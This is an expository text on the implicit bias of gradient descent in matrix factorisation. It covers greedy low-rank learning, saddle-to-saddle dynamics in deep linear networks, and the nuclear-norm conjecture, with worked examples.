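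Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, define incremental learning for an α that is small but not vanishing. Learning is incremental if, at some moment, the larger component has reached a fraction f of its target while the smaller is still below a fraction s of its own, where f is above 3/4 and s is below 1/4. At α = 10⁻⁶, learning is incremental for eigenvalues of 4 and 1, because the second has reached only about 0.01% of its target when the first reaches 95%. It is not incremental for eigenvalues of 4 and 3.5, where the second has reached 69% by then. Gissin and colleagues also prove bounds on the largest α that still gives incremental learning. This largest α depends on the ratio of the two eigenvalues and very strongly on depth.

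These results all start the product in the eigenbasis of the target, which random weights do not do. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, remove that restriction at depth 2. Let the product start at αB, where B is any fixed invertible matrix that is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. In the eigenbasis of W*, gradient flow has the exact solution

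W(t) = α·S·(B⁻¹ + αH)⁻¹·S

where S is diagonal with entries e^(μᵢt) and H is diagonal with entries (e^(2μᵢt) − 1)/μᵢ, or 2t where μᵢ is zero. Once αe^(2μᵢt) is large for some direction, αH swamps B⁻¹ there, and the starting matrix no longer matters. Directions with smaller eigenvalues are still tiny at that time.

Min and Vidal use this formula to derive a time window for each rank k. If the non-zero eigenvalues are distinct and α is small enough, the product stays within a chosen tolerance of the best rank-k approximation from time log(C/α)/(2μₖ) to time log(c/α)/(2μₖ₊₁). The constants C and c depend on the tolerance, the largest eigenvalue and the shape of B. For example, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, an identity start with α = 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 0.1 in the largest singular value, their result for aligned starts gives a rank-1 window from time 2.4 to time 5.8.

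The main difficulty of recovery comes from having few measurements. The gradient at zero then generally has different eigenvectors from W*, and fitting one component changes the gradients for the others. In the aligned case with full observation, learning one eigenvalue does not affect the gradient for another.

### The greedy algorithm

Zhiyuan Li, Yuping Luo and Kaifeng Lyu address this case in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* by comparing gradient flow with an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning, or GLRL. It works on symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, written as W = UUᵀ. (One can turn a problem with two separate factors into this form by stacking them into one taller matrix.) As before, G is the gradient of the loss ℓ at W. The algorithm starts with W = 0 and no columns in U, and then repeats three steps:

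1. Compute the largest eigenvalue of −G. If it is zero or negative, return W.
2. Otherwise, add the column √ε·u to U, where u is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue and ε is a very small number.
3. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until the gradient vanishes, then go back to step 1.

After r rounds, U has r columns, so W has rank at most r.

The eigenvalue test works because the new column changes W by εuuᵀ, which changes the loss by about ε·uᵀGu. This is −ε times the largest eigenvalue of −G. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that another column would lower the loss, and its eigenvector is the direction that lowers it fastest. If no eigenvalue is positive, W is already optimal among matrices of every rank. For any other candidate V without negative eigenvalues, convexity gives

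ℓ(V) ≥ ℓ(W) + ⟨G, V⟩ − ⟨G, W⟩

The last term is zero because GU = 0 at a stationary point, and ⟨G, V⟩ cannot be negative when G has no negative eigenvalues.

For example, suppose a symmetric 2×2 matrix has 1 in the top left corner, 2 in both off-diagonal positions, and a missing bottom right entry. At W = 0, −G is the matrix of observed entries with a zero in the gap. Its eigenvalues are 2.56 and −1.56, and its top eigenvector is (0.79, 0.62). GLRL adds a tiny column in this direction, and gradient descent lengthens and turns it until it reaches (1, 2), which fits every known entry. The gradient is now zero, so the algorithm stops at rank 1 and fills the gap with 4.

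The column must be able to change direction after GLRL adds it. Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, an earlier greedy method, picks new directions in the same way but keeps them fixed and adjusts only their coefficients. In the 2×2 example, it could not fit the data at rank 1, because the data require an off-diagonal entry twice as large as the top left entry, and in any multiple of uuᵀ it is only 0.78 times as large. When Li, Luo and Lyu tried both methods on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 25% of its entries observed, GLRL recovered the matrix fully and Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit did not.

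Each round of GLRL continues from where the previous one stopped, so an unlucky early round can lead to a higher final rank than is needed to fit the data. This happens for some disconnected patterns of observed entries.

### Why gradient flow leaves zero along a single path

GLRL starts each round by adding one column in a chosen direction. Gradient flow starts with a full matrix U of small random numbers, so it is not obvious why the two should follow the same trajectory.

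Near zero, G hardly differs from its value G₀ at W = 0. In matrix completion, −G₀ is the table of observed entries with zeros in the gaps. Gradient flow is then approximately dU/dt = −G₀U. If −G₀ has eigenvalues μ₁ > μ₂ ≥ … with eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, the solution is

U(t) = (Σᵢ e^(μᵢt) vᵢvᵢᵀ) U(0)

This is a continuous version of power iteration, a standard way to find the top eigenvector of a matrix. Power iteration multiplies a random vector by the matrix again and again, and the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually drowns out the others. Gradient flow does the same to every column of U at once. All the columns turn towards v₁ or its opposite, and the product approaches a rank-1 matrix:

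W(t) ≈ e^(2μ₁t) · (v₁ᵀW(0)v₁) · v₁v₁ᵀ

This expression depends on the initialisation W(0) only through v₁ᵀW(0)v₁, and a smaller value only delays the growth. Different small initialisations therefore follow nearly the same path at different times. A general dynamical system with one fastest-growing direction would have two such paths, one on each side of the unstable point. Here the path along −v₁v₁ᵀ is impossible because W cannot have negative eigenvalues.

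The approximation breaks down once W is large enough to change G. Power iteration therefore has to finish its work while W is still small, and a small α gives it time to do so. Suppose the start has size α and we follow the approximation until W has size ρ. The slowest terms to fade are the mixed ones in v₁v₂ᵀ, which grow at rate μ₁ + μ₂ while the main term grows at rate 2μ₁. Relative to the main term, they have shrunk by a factor of (α/ρ)^((μ₁−μ₂)/(2μ₁)). Treating G as constant adds a relative error of order ρ. The two errors are equal when both are of order

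α^((μ₁−μ₂)/(3μ₁−μ₂))

Li, Luo and Lyu prove this rate for the distance between gradient flow and the GLRL path. The exponent is 3/11 when the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and it goes to zero as the two eigenvalues approach each other.

### What the theorems prove

The theorem for the first phase assumes only that μ₁ is positive and larger than μ₂, and that the component of the initialisation along v₁v₁ᵀ stays at least a fixed fraction of its size as it shrinks. If we measure time from when the flow leaves zero, then at any fixed time the product converges to the first phase of GLRL as α → 0. Every matrix on that limiting path has rank at most 1. The theorem holds for any smooth convex loss, so it requires neither RIP nor random measurements.

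A result about fixed times doesn't determine where training ends. A second theorem shows that, in the limit α → 0, gradient flow ends at the rank-1 endpoint of the first phase if that phase stays bounded and its endpoint minimises the loss over all matrices without negative eigenvalues. The theorem also requires the loss to be analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series), which the squared loss is. In the 2×2 example, gradient flow from vanishingly small initialisation therefore fills the gap with 4, even though U has room for a second column. Li, Luo and Lyu used the same theorem to build a 4×4 counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

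If the rank-1 endpoint is not a minimiser, gradient flow eventually moves away from it for any fixed positive α. At depth 2 and full width, every stationary point of the loss over U is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where some direction lowers the loss at second order. From a random start, gradient flow converges to a strict saddle with probability 0. A smaller α makes it stay near the endpoint longer.

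For the later phases, Li, Luo and Lyu prove a conditional theorem. Suppose GLRL has stopped at a matrix W̄ of rank at most r that does not minimise the loss over all ranks, and let v₁ now be the top eigenvector of −G at W̄. The theorem has three premises:

1. Eigenvalue gap: the largest eigenvalue of −G at W̄ is strictly larger than the second largest.
2. Local optimality: W̄ is a local minimiser of the loss among matrices of rank at most r without negative eigenvalues.
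3. Alignment on arrival: as α → 0, gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to W̄, and the remaining difference W − W̄ keeps a definite share along v₁v₁ᵀ.

Under these premises, gradient flow leaves W̄ along the path that GLRL takes in its next phase. If the premises hold at every stopping point of GLRL, gradient flow passes close to each of these points in turn until it reaches a minimiser.

The eigenvalue gap assumption fails when the top two eigenvalues are equal. If a fully observed target has two equal largest eigenvalues, both directions start growing at the same time and the rank goes from 0 to 2 in one step. The assumption is still mild, because almost any small change to the data makes the eigenvalues unequal. Assuming that W̄ is locally optimal is also mild, because gradient descent rarely settles at a saddle and W̄ need not be the best matrix of its rank.

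Alignment on arrival is harder to check because it depends on the whole trajectory to W̄ as well as on the loss there. During the first phase, the components outside the leading direction are very small, and their growth rates change as the fit improves. To prove alignment, one must show that enough of the right component remains. Alignment can fail for special initialisations. For example, if U(0) has rank 1, gradient flow never raises the rank of U, so it cannot leave a rank-1 stopping point in a new direction. Li, Luo and Lyu expect their conditions to hold generically and leave the proof to future work.

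The theory of the later phases is better established when the measurements satisfy RIP. In 2023, Jikai Jin and colleagues analysed gradient descent for that case, following the symmetric depth-2 factorisation through all its phases, from rank 1 up to the rank of the target. Their analysis doesn't cover matrix completion, where RIP fails. Min and Vidal say this kind of trajectory analysis has given the most general results on matrix factorisation, though its bounds don't specify exactly how small the initialisation must be or when to stop.

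Later papers sometimes present the greedy account as more settled than it is. For example, *InRank* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) states an informal theorem, without any of the three premises, that a linear network of any depth with infinitesimal weights follows the greedy trajectory to the end. The paper uses this idea to design a training method that represents each layer's accumulated change as a low-rank matrix and raises its rank as needed. On the language model GPT-2, the method performed about as well as ordinary training with at most 33% of the full rank. This result does not test the theorem about vanishing weights, because it concerns changes to weights that start at ordinary size.

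### Greedy learning at depth 3 and beyond

The power-iteration argument relies on G₀ multiplying U directly. At depth 3 and above, each layer's gradient contains a product of at least two other layers, so near zero there is none of the linear growth that power iteration requires. Singular values instead follow the growth law derived earlier, growing very slowly at first and then abruptly.

Li, Luo and Lyu define a deep version of GLRL for this case. In each round, the algorithm widens the network by one. The outer layers gain a small column and a small row along u, the unit-length top eigenvector of −G, and each inner layer gains a small diagonal entry. Each addition has size ε^(1/L), so the product gains a rank-1 term of size ε. Gradient descent then trains all the layers until it stops, and the algorithm repeats the eigenvalue test.

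Their theorem covers the first phase from a product that starts at α times the identity, with balanced layers. It assumes that the largest eigenvalue μ₁ of −G₀ is positive, unique and at least as large in absolute value as every other eigenvalue. (The authors believe a better proof could remove the condition on absolute values.) After a wait of

α^(−(1−2/L)) / ((L − 2)μ₁)

the product follows the first phase of deep GLRL, with an error of order α^(4/(L(L+2))). The wait is the same as in the earlier calculation with constant pulls. At any fixed time after it, all the eigenvalues except the largest are still of order α. If the first phase ends at a minimiser, then under a further regularity condition gradient flow passes within a distance of order α of it, a much better guarantee than at depth 2 for the same α.

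The identity start matters because it gives every direction the same initial size. At depth 2, making one direction larger by a constant factor at the start changes its switching time only by a constant, which is negligible beside log(1/α). At depth 3, it can change the order in which the directions grow. Suppose all the matrices are diagonal, and two directions with pulls of 1 and 0.5 have singular values that start at α and 27α. The first takes time α^(−1/3) to grow and the second takes two-thirds as long, so the direction with the weaker pull grows first, however small α is.

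Deep GLRL has no counterpart to the conditional theorem for later phases. Li, Luo and Lyu conjecture that each later phase multiplies the unwanted singular values by only a constant, as the first phase does, and their experiments support this.

### The saddle-to-saddle conjecture

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They follow the individual weight matrices, whereas Li, Luo and Lyu follow the product. They draw the initial weights as independent Gaussians, which are not exactly balanced, and study the limit as their common scale goes to zero.

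They conjecture that, with probability 1, the trajectory then converges to a chain of paths between saddles. The first path leaves the saddle at zero and ends at a saddle where the product has rank 1. A network with only k neurons in each hidden layer could follow the k-th path, apart from a rotation of the hidden layers that leaves the product unchanged. The chain ends at a global minimum, or goes to infinity if the loss has no finite minimum. Each saddle appears as a plateau on a plot of the loss.

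Their theorem establishes the first path, assuming that the gradient at zero has a unique largest singular value. It holds with probability 1 at depths 2 and 3, and with probability at least 1/2 at greater depths. The diagonal example above, in which the weaker direction leaves first, must therefore have probability zero under random initialisation at depth 3. The guarantee is weaker beyond depth 3 because Jacot and colleagues could not rule out that gradient flow gets stuck at zero, which is a strict saddle only at depth 2, or at a saddle connected to it. They conjecture that the true probability is 1 at every depth.

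Jacot and colleagues find the same waiting times as Li, Luo and Lyu, but they use α for the scale of each layer rather than the scale of the product. At depth L ≥ 3, their waiting time is of order α^(−(L−2)), which becomes α^(−(1−2/L)) when α is the scale of the product.

Jacot and colleagues name two obstacles to proving the rest of the chain. One is the alignment problem again: gradient flow may approach the second saddle along a bad direction. Random initial weights avoid such directions at the first saddle, but nothing randomises the weights again before they reach the second. Adding a little Gaussian noise near each saddle would solve this, but it would also change the training method.

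The other obstacle arises only at depth 3 and above, where the loss has a different shape around the later saddles than around zero. At zero, the first L − 1 derivatives of the loss all vanish. At the rank-1 saddle, the loss curves upwards in the directions that a rank-1 network can already use, but is flat to second order in the escape directions. A proof has to handle both kinds of direction together.

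Jacot and colleagues trained a network of depth 4 and width 100 to complete a 10×10 matrix of rank 3. The loss plateaued three times, first at the saddle at zero and then at two later saddles, and the weights stayed close to the paths that a greedy algorithm predicts.

In *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022) saw the same pattern with RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts its step size to recent gradients. They trained a depth-6 network to recover a 100×100 matrix of rank 6 from 30% of its entries. The loss went through six stages, each a plateau followed by a steep fall. They also prove that a modified RMSProp approaches a point with almost no gradient and no strong downward curvature, and their bound on the number of iterations is proportional to the rank of the target. This is consistent with one stage per rank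 but does not establish it, because the bound covers only the total number of iterations, not what happens in each stage. The theorem also assumes that every entry is observed, unlike the experiment.

In *Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a complete chain of saddles for a different algorithm, which updates the directions and magnitudes of the components separately. They show that, for a fully observed target, it passes one saddle for each non-zero eigenvalue, learning one eigenvalue and its eigenvector at a time. They then drop the extra columns and extract the components one by one with a rank-1 model. For ordinary gradient flow, *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) still describes the movement from saddle to saddle as an empirical observation.

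### A test on a 20×20 matrix

Li, Luo and Lyu tested the equivalence on a matrix completion problem to which no RIP guarantee applies. The target was a random symmetric 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with nonzero eigenvalues 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31. They observed each symmetric pair of entries with probability 30%, which gives about 63 of the 210 independent entries. This is only slightly more than the 57 degrees of freedom of a symmetric 20×20 matrix of rank 3.

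They first ran GLRL with ε = 10⁻⁷. It went through three phases and ended at the target W*, which gave them four reference points: zero, the two intermediate stopping points and W*. They then trained full-width factorisations by gradient descent from random starts of several sizes, with 20 random seeds for each size at depth 2. Throughout training, they measured the distance from the product to the nearest point on the GLRL trajectory.

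At depth 2, the distance shrank as the starting weights got smaller, as the theory predicts. Gradient descent also passed close to the same intermediate stopping points as GLRL, and it came much closer to them at depths 3 and 4 than at depth 2. The deeper networks spent so long near the saddles that the experiments used adaptive step sizes to finish training in a million steps.

This agreement goes beyond what the theorems guarantee, since it covers the second and third phases, for which alignment on arrival is unproved. But all the runs used the same target, so they show that greedy learning can persist through every phase, not how often it does.

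Partial observation narrowed the gap between the top two eigenvalues, which weakened the theoretical guarantee. The two largest eigenvalues of W* differ by a factor of about 2, but those of −G₀ were 6.23 and 5.41, a factor of only 1.15. The exponent in the first-phase theorem is therefore about 0.06, so an initialisation a million times smaller would reduce the error bound by a factor of only about 2.3.

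A further experiment confirmed that the slow convergence comes from the unwanted directions in the random start. Li, Luo and Lyu compared random full-rank starts with rank-1 starts of the same size along the top eigenvector of −G₀. They measured how close each came to a reference matrix on the first-phase path, computed from a start of size 10⁻⁴⁸. The rank-1 starts came closer by orders of magnitude. GLRL can therefore start from much larger weights than ordinary gradient descent would need for the same accuracy, so it is also a practical way to compute the limit of vanishing initialisation.

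## When training finds the minimum nuclear-norm solution

Gunasekar and colleagues gave the first detailed explanation of low-rank recovery, conjecturing that gradient descent on the factors minimises the nuclear norm. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* gives a 4×4 counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in general. It has been proved for the case where the measurement matrices commute.

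### The conjecture

Gunasekar and colleagues consider symmetric measurement matrices Aᵢ, none of which is a combination of the others, and a product W = UUᵀ with a full d×d matrix U. Gradient flow starts from αW₀, where W₀ is any fixed full-rank matrix of this form, and runs until it stops at a matrix W∞(α). The conjecture concerns what happens to this endpoint as α goes to zero:

If W∞(α) has a limit and that limit fits every measurement, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all matrices that fit the measurements and have no negative eigenvalues.

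For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, the nuclear norm is the trace. Several matrices may share the smallest trace, and under the conjecture training could reach any of them. The conjecture also doesn't involve a target matrix W*, so it would apply even with far too few measurements to recover one.

### The experiments behind it

The first evidence came from the 50×50 recovery problem with 300 random measurements. When U started with a Frobenius norm of 0.0001, the nuclear norm of the solution was almost exactly the minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues then cut the number of measurements to 25, too few to recover a rank-2 matrix of that size. Gradient descent still clearly favoured fits with a low nuclear norm.

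They saw similar trends in matrix completion, both with uniformly random entries and with entries concentrated in a few rows and columns. On the MovieLens 100K ratings, the minimum nuclear norm was 8,391. The factorisation reached 8,876, and gradient descent directly on the entries reached 20,912. The factorisation's error on held-out ratings was 0.263, slightly better than the 0.288 of the minimum nuclear-norm solution.

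They also searched small problems exhaustively. A symmetric 3×3 matrix has six independent entries, so there are 15 ways to observe four of them. For each of these, they tried ten values per observed entry, giving 150,000 problems in all, and kept only those with a completion that had no negative eigenvalues. From starting norms of 0.00001 and 0.001, most runs ended close to the minimum nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for the largest deviations. This tendency was weaker from a starting norm of 1.

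In some of the larger experiments, the solution's nuclear norm was visibly above the minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that the initialisation was too large, the numerical approximation was poor, or the conjecture needed weakening. Arora and colleagues later pointed out that the gaps appeared in the problems with few measurements.

### The proof for commuting measurements

Two matrices commute if AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ. Symmetric matrices that all commute with one another share a set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors q₁, …, q_d. Write aᵢₖ for the eigenvalue of Aᵢ that belongs to qₖ, and wₖ = qₖᵀWqₖ for the k-th diagonal entry of W in this basis. Then

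⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ = Σₖ aᵢₖwₖ

so the measurements depend only on these d diagonal entries.

Let W start at α times the identity. At depth 2 it follows dW/dt = −(GW + WG), where G = Σᵢ rᵢAᵢ and rᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ − yᵢ is the i-th residual. Since G is diagonal in the shared basis, W stays diagonal there too. Its eigenvectors never move, and its eigenvalues follow

dwₖ/dt = −2wₖ Σᵢ rᵢaᵢₖ

The matrix problem is now about a vector of d non-negative numbers. Its dynamics are the same as those of a diagonal linear network, in which every layer is a diagonal matrix.

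Let sᵢ be minus the integral of rᵢ over the whole of training. Integrating the equation gives wₖ = α·exp(2Σᵢ sᵢaᵢₖ). With νᵢ = 2sᵢ/log(1/α), this becomes

wₖ = α^(1−cₖ), where cₖ = Σᵢ νᵢaᵢₖ

Now let α go to zero. If wₖ tends to a positive number, the exponent must tend to zero, so cₖ tends to 1. If wₖ tends to zero, cₖ may settle below 1, but it cannot stay above 1, because wₖ would then grow without limit. So in the limit, cₖ ≤ 1 for every k, with equality wherever wₖ is positive.

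These are the optimality conditions for the smallest trace. Let V be any other fitting matrix without negative eigenvalues, and let vₖ = qₖᵀVqₖ, which cannot be negative. V and W have the same measurements, so Σₖ cₖvₖ and Σₖ cₖwₖ both equal Σᵢ νᵢyᵢ. Hence

trace V = Σₖ vₖ ≥ Σₖ cₖvₖ = Σₖ cₖwₖ = trace W

and no fitting matrix has a smaller nuclear norm than W. (If the νᵢ do not converge as α shrinks, the same steps hold with an error that goes to zero.)

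The original theorem assumes that training converges to a solution that fits the data. Chou and colleagues report a proof of this convergence in *Compressive Sensing* for the vector problem with identity initialisation, provided that some non-negative vector fits the data.

The argument does not depend on how the residuals shrink. Gunasekar and colleagues note that it therefore also covers training on a subset of the measurements at each step, as in stochastic gradient descent, if the steps are infinitesimal and the loss reaches zero. The exponential formula does not hold with finite steps or momentum.

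At depth 2, the result does not require starting from a multiple of the identity. Starting from αW₀ instead multiplies each wₖ by the fixed number qₖᵀW₀qₖ, whose logarithm is negligible compared with log(1/α) when α is small. *On implicit regularization* (2020) also dropped the identity assumption, for commuting measurement matrices that are multiples of projections.

### A diagonal example

Take d = 3, with A₁ = diag(1, 0, 0.4), A₂ = diag(0, 1, 0.4) and both measurements equal to 1. A diagonal matrix fits if

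w₁ + 0.4w₃ = 1 and w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 1

The solution diag(0, 0, 2.5) has rank 1 and nuclear norm 2.5, while diag(1, 1, 0) has rank 2 and nuclear norm 2. When training starts from a multiple of the identity, its endpoint approaches diag(1, 1, 0) as that multiple shrinks to zero. The multipliers ν₁ and ν₂ both tend to 1, which gives c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.8 in the limit. These values satisfy the optimality conditions.

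The unwanted third eigenvalue is about α^0.2, so it fades slowly. At α = 0.001 it still ends at 0.23, and at α = 0.000001 it ends at 0.062. The analysis that Chou and colleagues present gives the reason. For a fixed α, the depth-2 flow ends at the fit that minimises

Σₖ wₖ + (1/log(1/α)) · Σₖ (wₖ log wₖ − wₖ)

The first sum is the nuclear norm, and the weight on the second falls only logarithmically as α shrinks.

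*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a related diagonal network that can also represent negative numbers. As α goes from infinity to zero, the network's solution moves from the fit with the smallest sum of squares to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. A moderately large α is enough to get close to the first, but getting close to the second can require an exponentially small α. Woodworth and colleagues suggest this is why matrix factorisation experiments had struggled to show the limiting behaviour clearly. Small gaps in nuclear norm may therefore be consistent with the conjecture, but a counterexample that holds in the limit would still disprove it.

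### The same result at every depth

Arora and colleagues extended the theorem to every depth. With commuting measurements and an identity start, the eigenvectors again stay fixed, and the growth law becomes dwₖ/dt = −L·wₖ^(2−2/L)·Σᵢ rᵢaᵢₖ. For L ≥ 3 its solution is

wₖ = α(1 − cₖ)^(−L/(L−2))

where cₖ is again Σᵢ νᵢaᵢₖ, but νᵢ is now (L − 2)α^(1−2/L)sᵢ. Since wₖ is positive and finite, cₖ stays below 1. As α goes to zero, wₖ can remain positive only if cₖ tends to 1. These are the same optimality conditions as before, so the limit again has the smallest nuclear norm.

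Depth does change how quickly training approaches this limit. In the diagonal example, the third eigenvalue ends at these values:

| α | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.23 | 0.045 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.00011 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0040 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Chou and colleagues give general bounds with the same contrast. If Q is the smallest possible nuclear norm, the relative excess over Q at depth 2 is at most log d / log(Q/(dα)). At depths L > 2, the bound shrinks in proportion to α^(1−2/L). For d = 3 and Q = 2, guaranteeing an excess below 1% requires an α of about 10⁻⁴⁸ at depth 2 and 6 × 10⁻⁶ at depth 3. These are worst-case figures, and the example gets within 1% at depth 2 once α is about 10⁻⁵.

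From depth 3 on, the identity start matters. If wₖ starts at αxₖ, the condition cₖ ≤ 1 becomes cₖ ≤ xₖ^(−(1−2/L)), and training minimises a sum of the eigenvalues weighted by these upper bounds. Suppose the third eigenvalue in the example starts at 8α and the other two at α. At depth 3 its weight is 1/2, so the weighted sum is 1.25 for diag(0, 0, 2.5) and 2 for diag(1, 1, 0). Training therefore ends at diag(0, 0, 2.5), which does not have the minimum nuclear norm, however small α is. The all-depth theorem is thus narrower than the original conjecture, which allowed any full-rank start.

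### Why Schatten quasi-norms do not explain depth

Deeper factorisations recover low-rank matrices from fewer entries. If depth 2 minimised the nuclear norm, a natural guess would be that greater depth minimises something closer to the rank. The obvious candidates are the Schatten quasi-norms, which for 0 < p < 1 are defined by

‖W‖_Sp^p = Σₖ σₖ^p

The sum of the singular values, each raised to the power p, is the nuclear norm at p = 1 and approaches the number of non-zero singular values as p goes to zero. The guess has a precedent in classification. Vardi describes a result showing that diagonal networks of depth L, trained to separate two classes, maximise a margin measured with a quasi-norm of exponent 2/L, so the preference for sparsity strengthens with depth in that setting.

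The diagonal example rules out the guess for matrix sensing. Training from the identity ends at diag(1, 1, 0) at every depth. Suppose we put a small number ε in the two off-diagonal positions of the top left 2×2 block. The new matrix still fits because the measurements depend only on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 1 + ε, 1 − ε and 0, which have the same sum as before. Since x^p is concave for p below 1, (1 + ε)^p + (1 − ε)^p is less than 2, so the new matrix has a smaller Schatten quasi-norm for every such p, however small ε is. The endpoint of training is therefore not even a local minimum of the quasi-norm among matrices that fit. Arora and colleagues constructed examples of this kind in every dimension from 3 up.

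The result also poses a problem for the nuclear-norm conjecture. The commuting theorem was the conjecture's main theoretical support, and it now supports the nuclear norm equally at depths 2, 3 and 10. If the commuting case is a good guide to general measurements, depth should make no difference in the limit. Arora and colleagues took the observed effect of depth as a reason to doubt that it is. The effect alone is not conclusive, because depth also changes how close training gets to the limit at a given α.

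### Greedy learning can fail here

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) credits Pesme and Flammarion with showing in 2023 that greedy low-rank learning does not carry over to diagonal networks. Commuting measurements reduce to such networks, so the greedy algorithm GLRL can give the wrong answer when the measurements commute.

Let A₁ = diag(1, 0, −0.5) and A₂ = diag(0, 1, 1.2), with measurements 0 and 1. At W = 0 the eigenvalues of −G are 0, 1 and 1.2, so GLRL starts with the third direction and raises w₃ to 0.71. At that point the eigenvalues of −G are 0.36, 0.15 and 0. GLRL then adds the first direction and ends at diag(0.42, 0, 0.83), which has rank 2 and nuclear norm 1.25.

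Depth-2 gradient flow also learns the third direction first, but by the time w₃ becomes large, w₂ has grown from α to about α^0.17, while w₁ is still near α. Because of this head start, w₂ grows large before w₁, even though the pull on w₂ is weaker. As w₂ rises to 1, w₃ falls back towards zero. In the limit, the flow ends at diag(0, 1, 0), which has rank 1 and nuclear norm 1.

This doesn't contradict the conditional theorem for GLRL's later phases, because two of the theorem's premises are false here. When the flow arrives at the first stopping point, its remaining error is mostly along the second direction, but the top eigenvector of −G is the first direction. The stopping point is also not a local minimiser among rank-1 matrices. The off-diagonal entries are unmeasured, so a rank-1 matrix can have any non-negative diagonal, and tilting it slightly towards the first direction lowers the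 loss.

### How few measurements commute

Commuting symmetric matrices are all diagonal in the same basis, so at most d of them can be linearly independent. Chou and colleagues object that this is too few for recovery, since a general d×d matrix of rank 1 has 2d − 1 degrees of freedom. For d = 100, there would be at most 100 independent measurements for 199 unknowns.

The count is less decisive for symmetric targets, because a symmetric rank-1 matrix has only d degrees of freedom, but recovery is still impossible in general. Suppose W* = vvᵀ, where v has no zero coordinates in the shared basis. Reversing the signs of some but not all of v's coordinates changes the off-diagonal entries of W* but none of the measurements. Even with all d commuting measurements, 2^(d−1) different rank-1 matrices therefore fit the data equally well. Training from the identity returns the diagonal matrix with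 the same diagonal, which has rank d and so is none of these matrices when d is at least 2.

In symmetric matrix completion, two measurements commute only if the observed entries share no row or column index, so two ratings by the same user violate the theorem's condition. The original 50×50 experiment also violated it, using 300 random measurements when the theorem could cover at most 50.

When the measurement matrices do not commute, the order of the updates matters. The exponential of a sum of matrices no longer equals the product of their exponentials, so the final W depends on more than the accumulated residuals. Gunasekar and colleagues note that alternating between just two non-commuting measurements can generally bring W close to any matrix without negative eigenvalues, if the residuals can vary wildly enough. A proof would therefore have to use the residuals that training actually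 produces. They expected these to vary smoothly enough for the effects of order to become negligible as α shrinks, and their numerical checks supported this.

### Why agreement under RIP is weak evidence

Proofs for measurements that satisfy the restricted isometry property (RIP) show that training recovers the low-rank target W*. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo proved that under a strong enough RIP condition, W* is both the lowest-rank fit and the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The conjecture therefore also appears to hold in this case, and *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (2021) cites the RIP proofs, along with proofs for the commuting case, as showing that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm. But a procedure that minimised rank and ignored the nuclear norm would also recover W*, so the RIP results don't show which of the two training minimises.

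Arora and colleagues make this objection to Li, Ma and Zhang's 2018 RIP proof, and it also applies to experiments with plenty of measurements. In the original study, the 300-measurement problem could not separate the two explanations because gradient descent recovered the target. The 25-measurement problem could have separated them, but Gunasekar and colleagues did not report any measure of the solutions' rank.

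## When training prefers lower rank to smaller nuclear norm

To tell whether training favours low rank or a small nuclear norm, we need a problem in which the two criteria select different matrices. A 2×2 matrix with one missing entry is enough.

### One missing entry

The earlier matrix has top row (1, 2) and bottom row (3, x), where x is the missing entry. Its determinant is x − 6, so it has rank 1 only when x = 6.

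To find the smallest nuclear norm, square the sum of the singular values:

(σ₁ + σ₂)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁σ₂

The first two terms add up to 14 + x², the sum of the squared entries, and σ₁σ₂ is the absolute value of the determinant. For x below 6, the squared nuclear norm is therefore 14 + x² + 2(6 − x), which equals (x − 1)² + 25. For x above 6, it is (x + 1)² + 1, which is more than 50. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 5, compared with √50 ≈ 7.07 at x = 6. At x = 1 the singular values are 3.62 and 1.38, so the matrix is far from rank 1.

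A depth-2 factorisation trained from very small weights approaches x = 6. At the start, −G has singular values 3.26 and 1.84, so one direction grows faster than the other, and the product is almost rank 1 while it is still tiny. Its entries, row by row, are then in the ratio 1 : 0.30 : 1.87 : 0.57. As this rank-1 matrix grows, its row and column directions turn until the known entries are 1, 2 and 3. A rank-1 matrix with those entries must have 6 as its missing entry. The residuals are now zero, so the gradient is zero and the second singular value does not grow.

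The theorem on the first phase of greedy low-rank learning makes this exact in the limit α → 0, once we stack the two factors into one taller matrix. It requires the rank-1 path to end at a perfect fit. The path does so here because the entries of the column and the row stay positive along it, and while they are positive the flow can stop only where it fits all three known values.

For a small but positive α, random weights give an x slightly below 6, because the second singular value has some time to grow. At depth 2, that singular value's final size is roughly proportional to α^0.43, so making α a thousand times smaller brings x about 20 times closer to 6.

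Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, ran a larger version of this test. They hid one entry of a 4×4 matrix that has rank 3 only if the missing entry is 1.2, and trained depth-2 factorisations from Gaussian initial weights with variances from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁶. Larger initial weights almost always led to rank 4. As the variance shrank, the first three singular values of the result kept their size while the fourth continued to fall.

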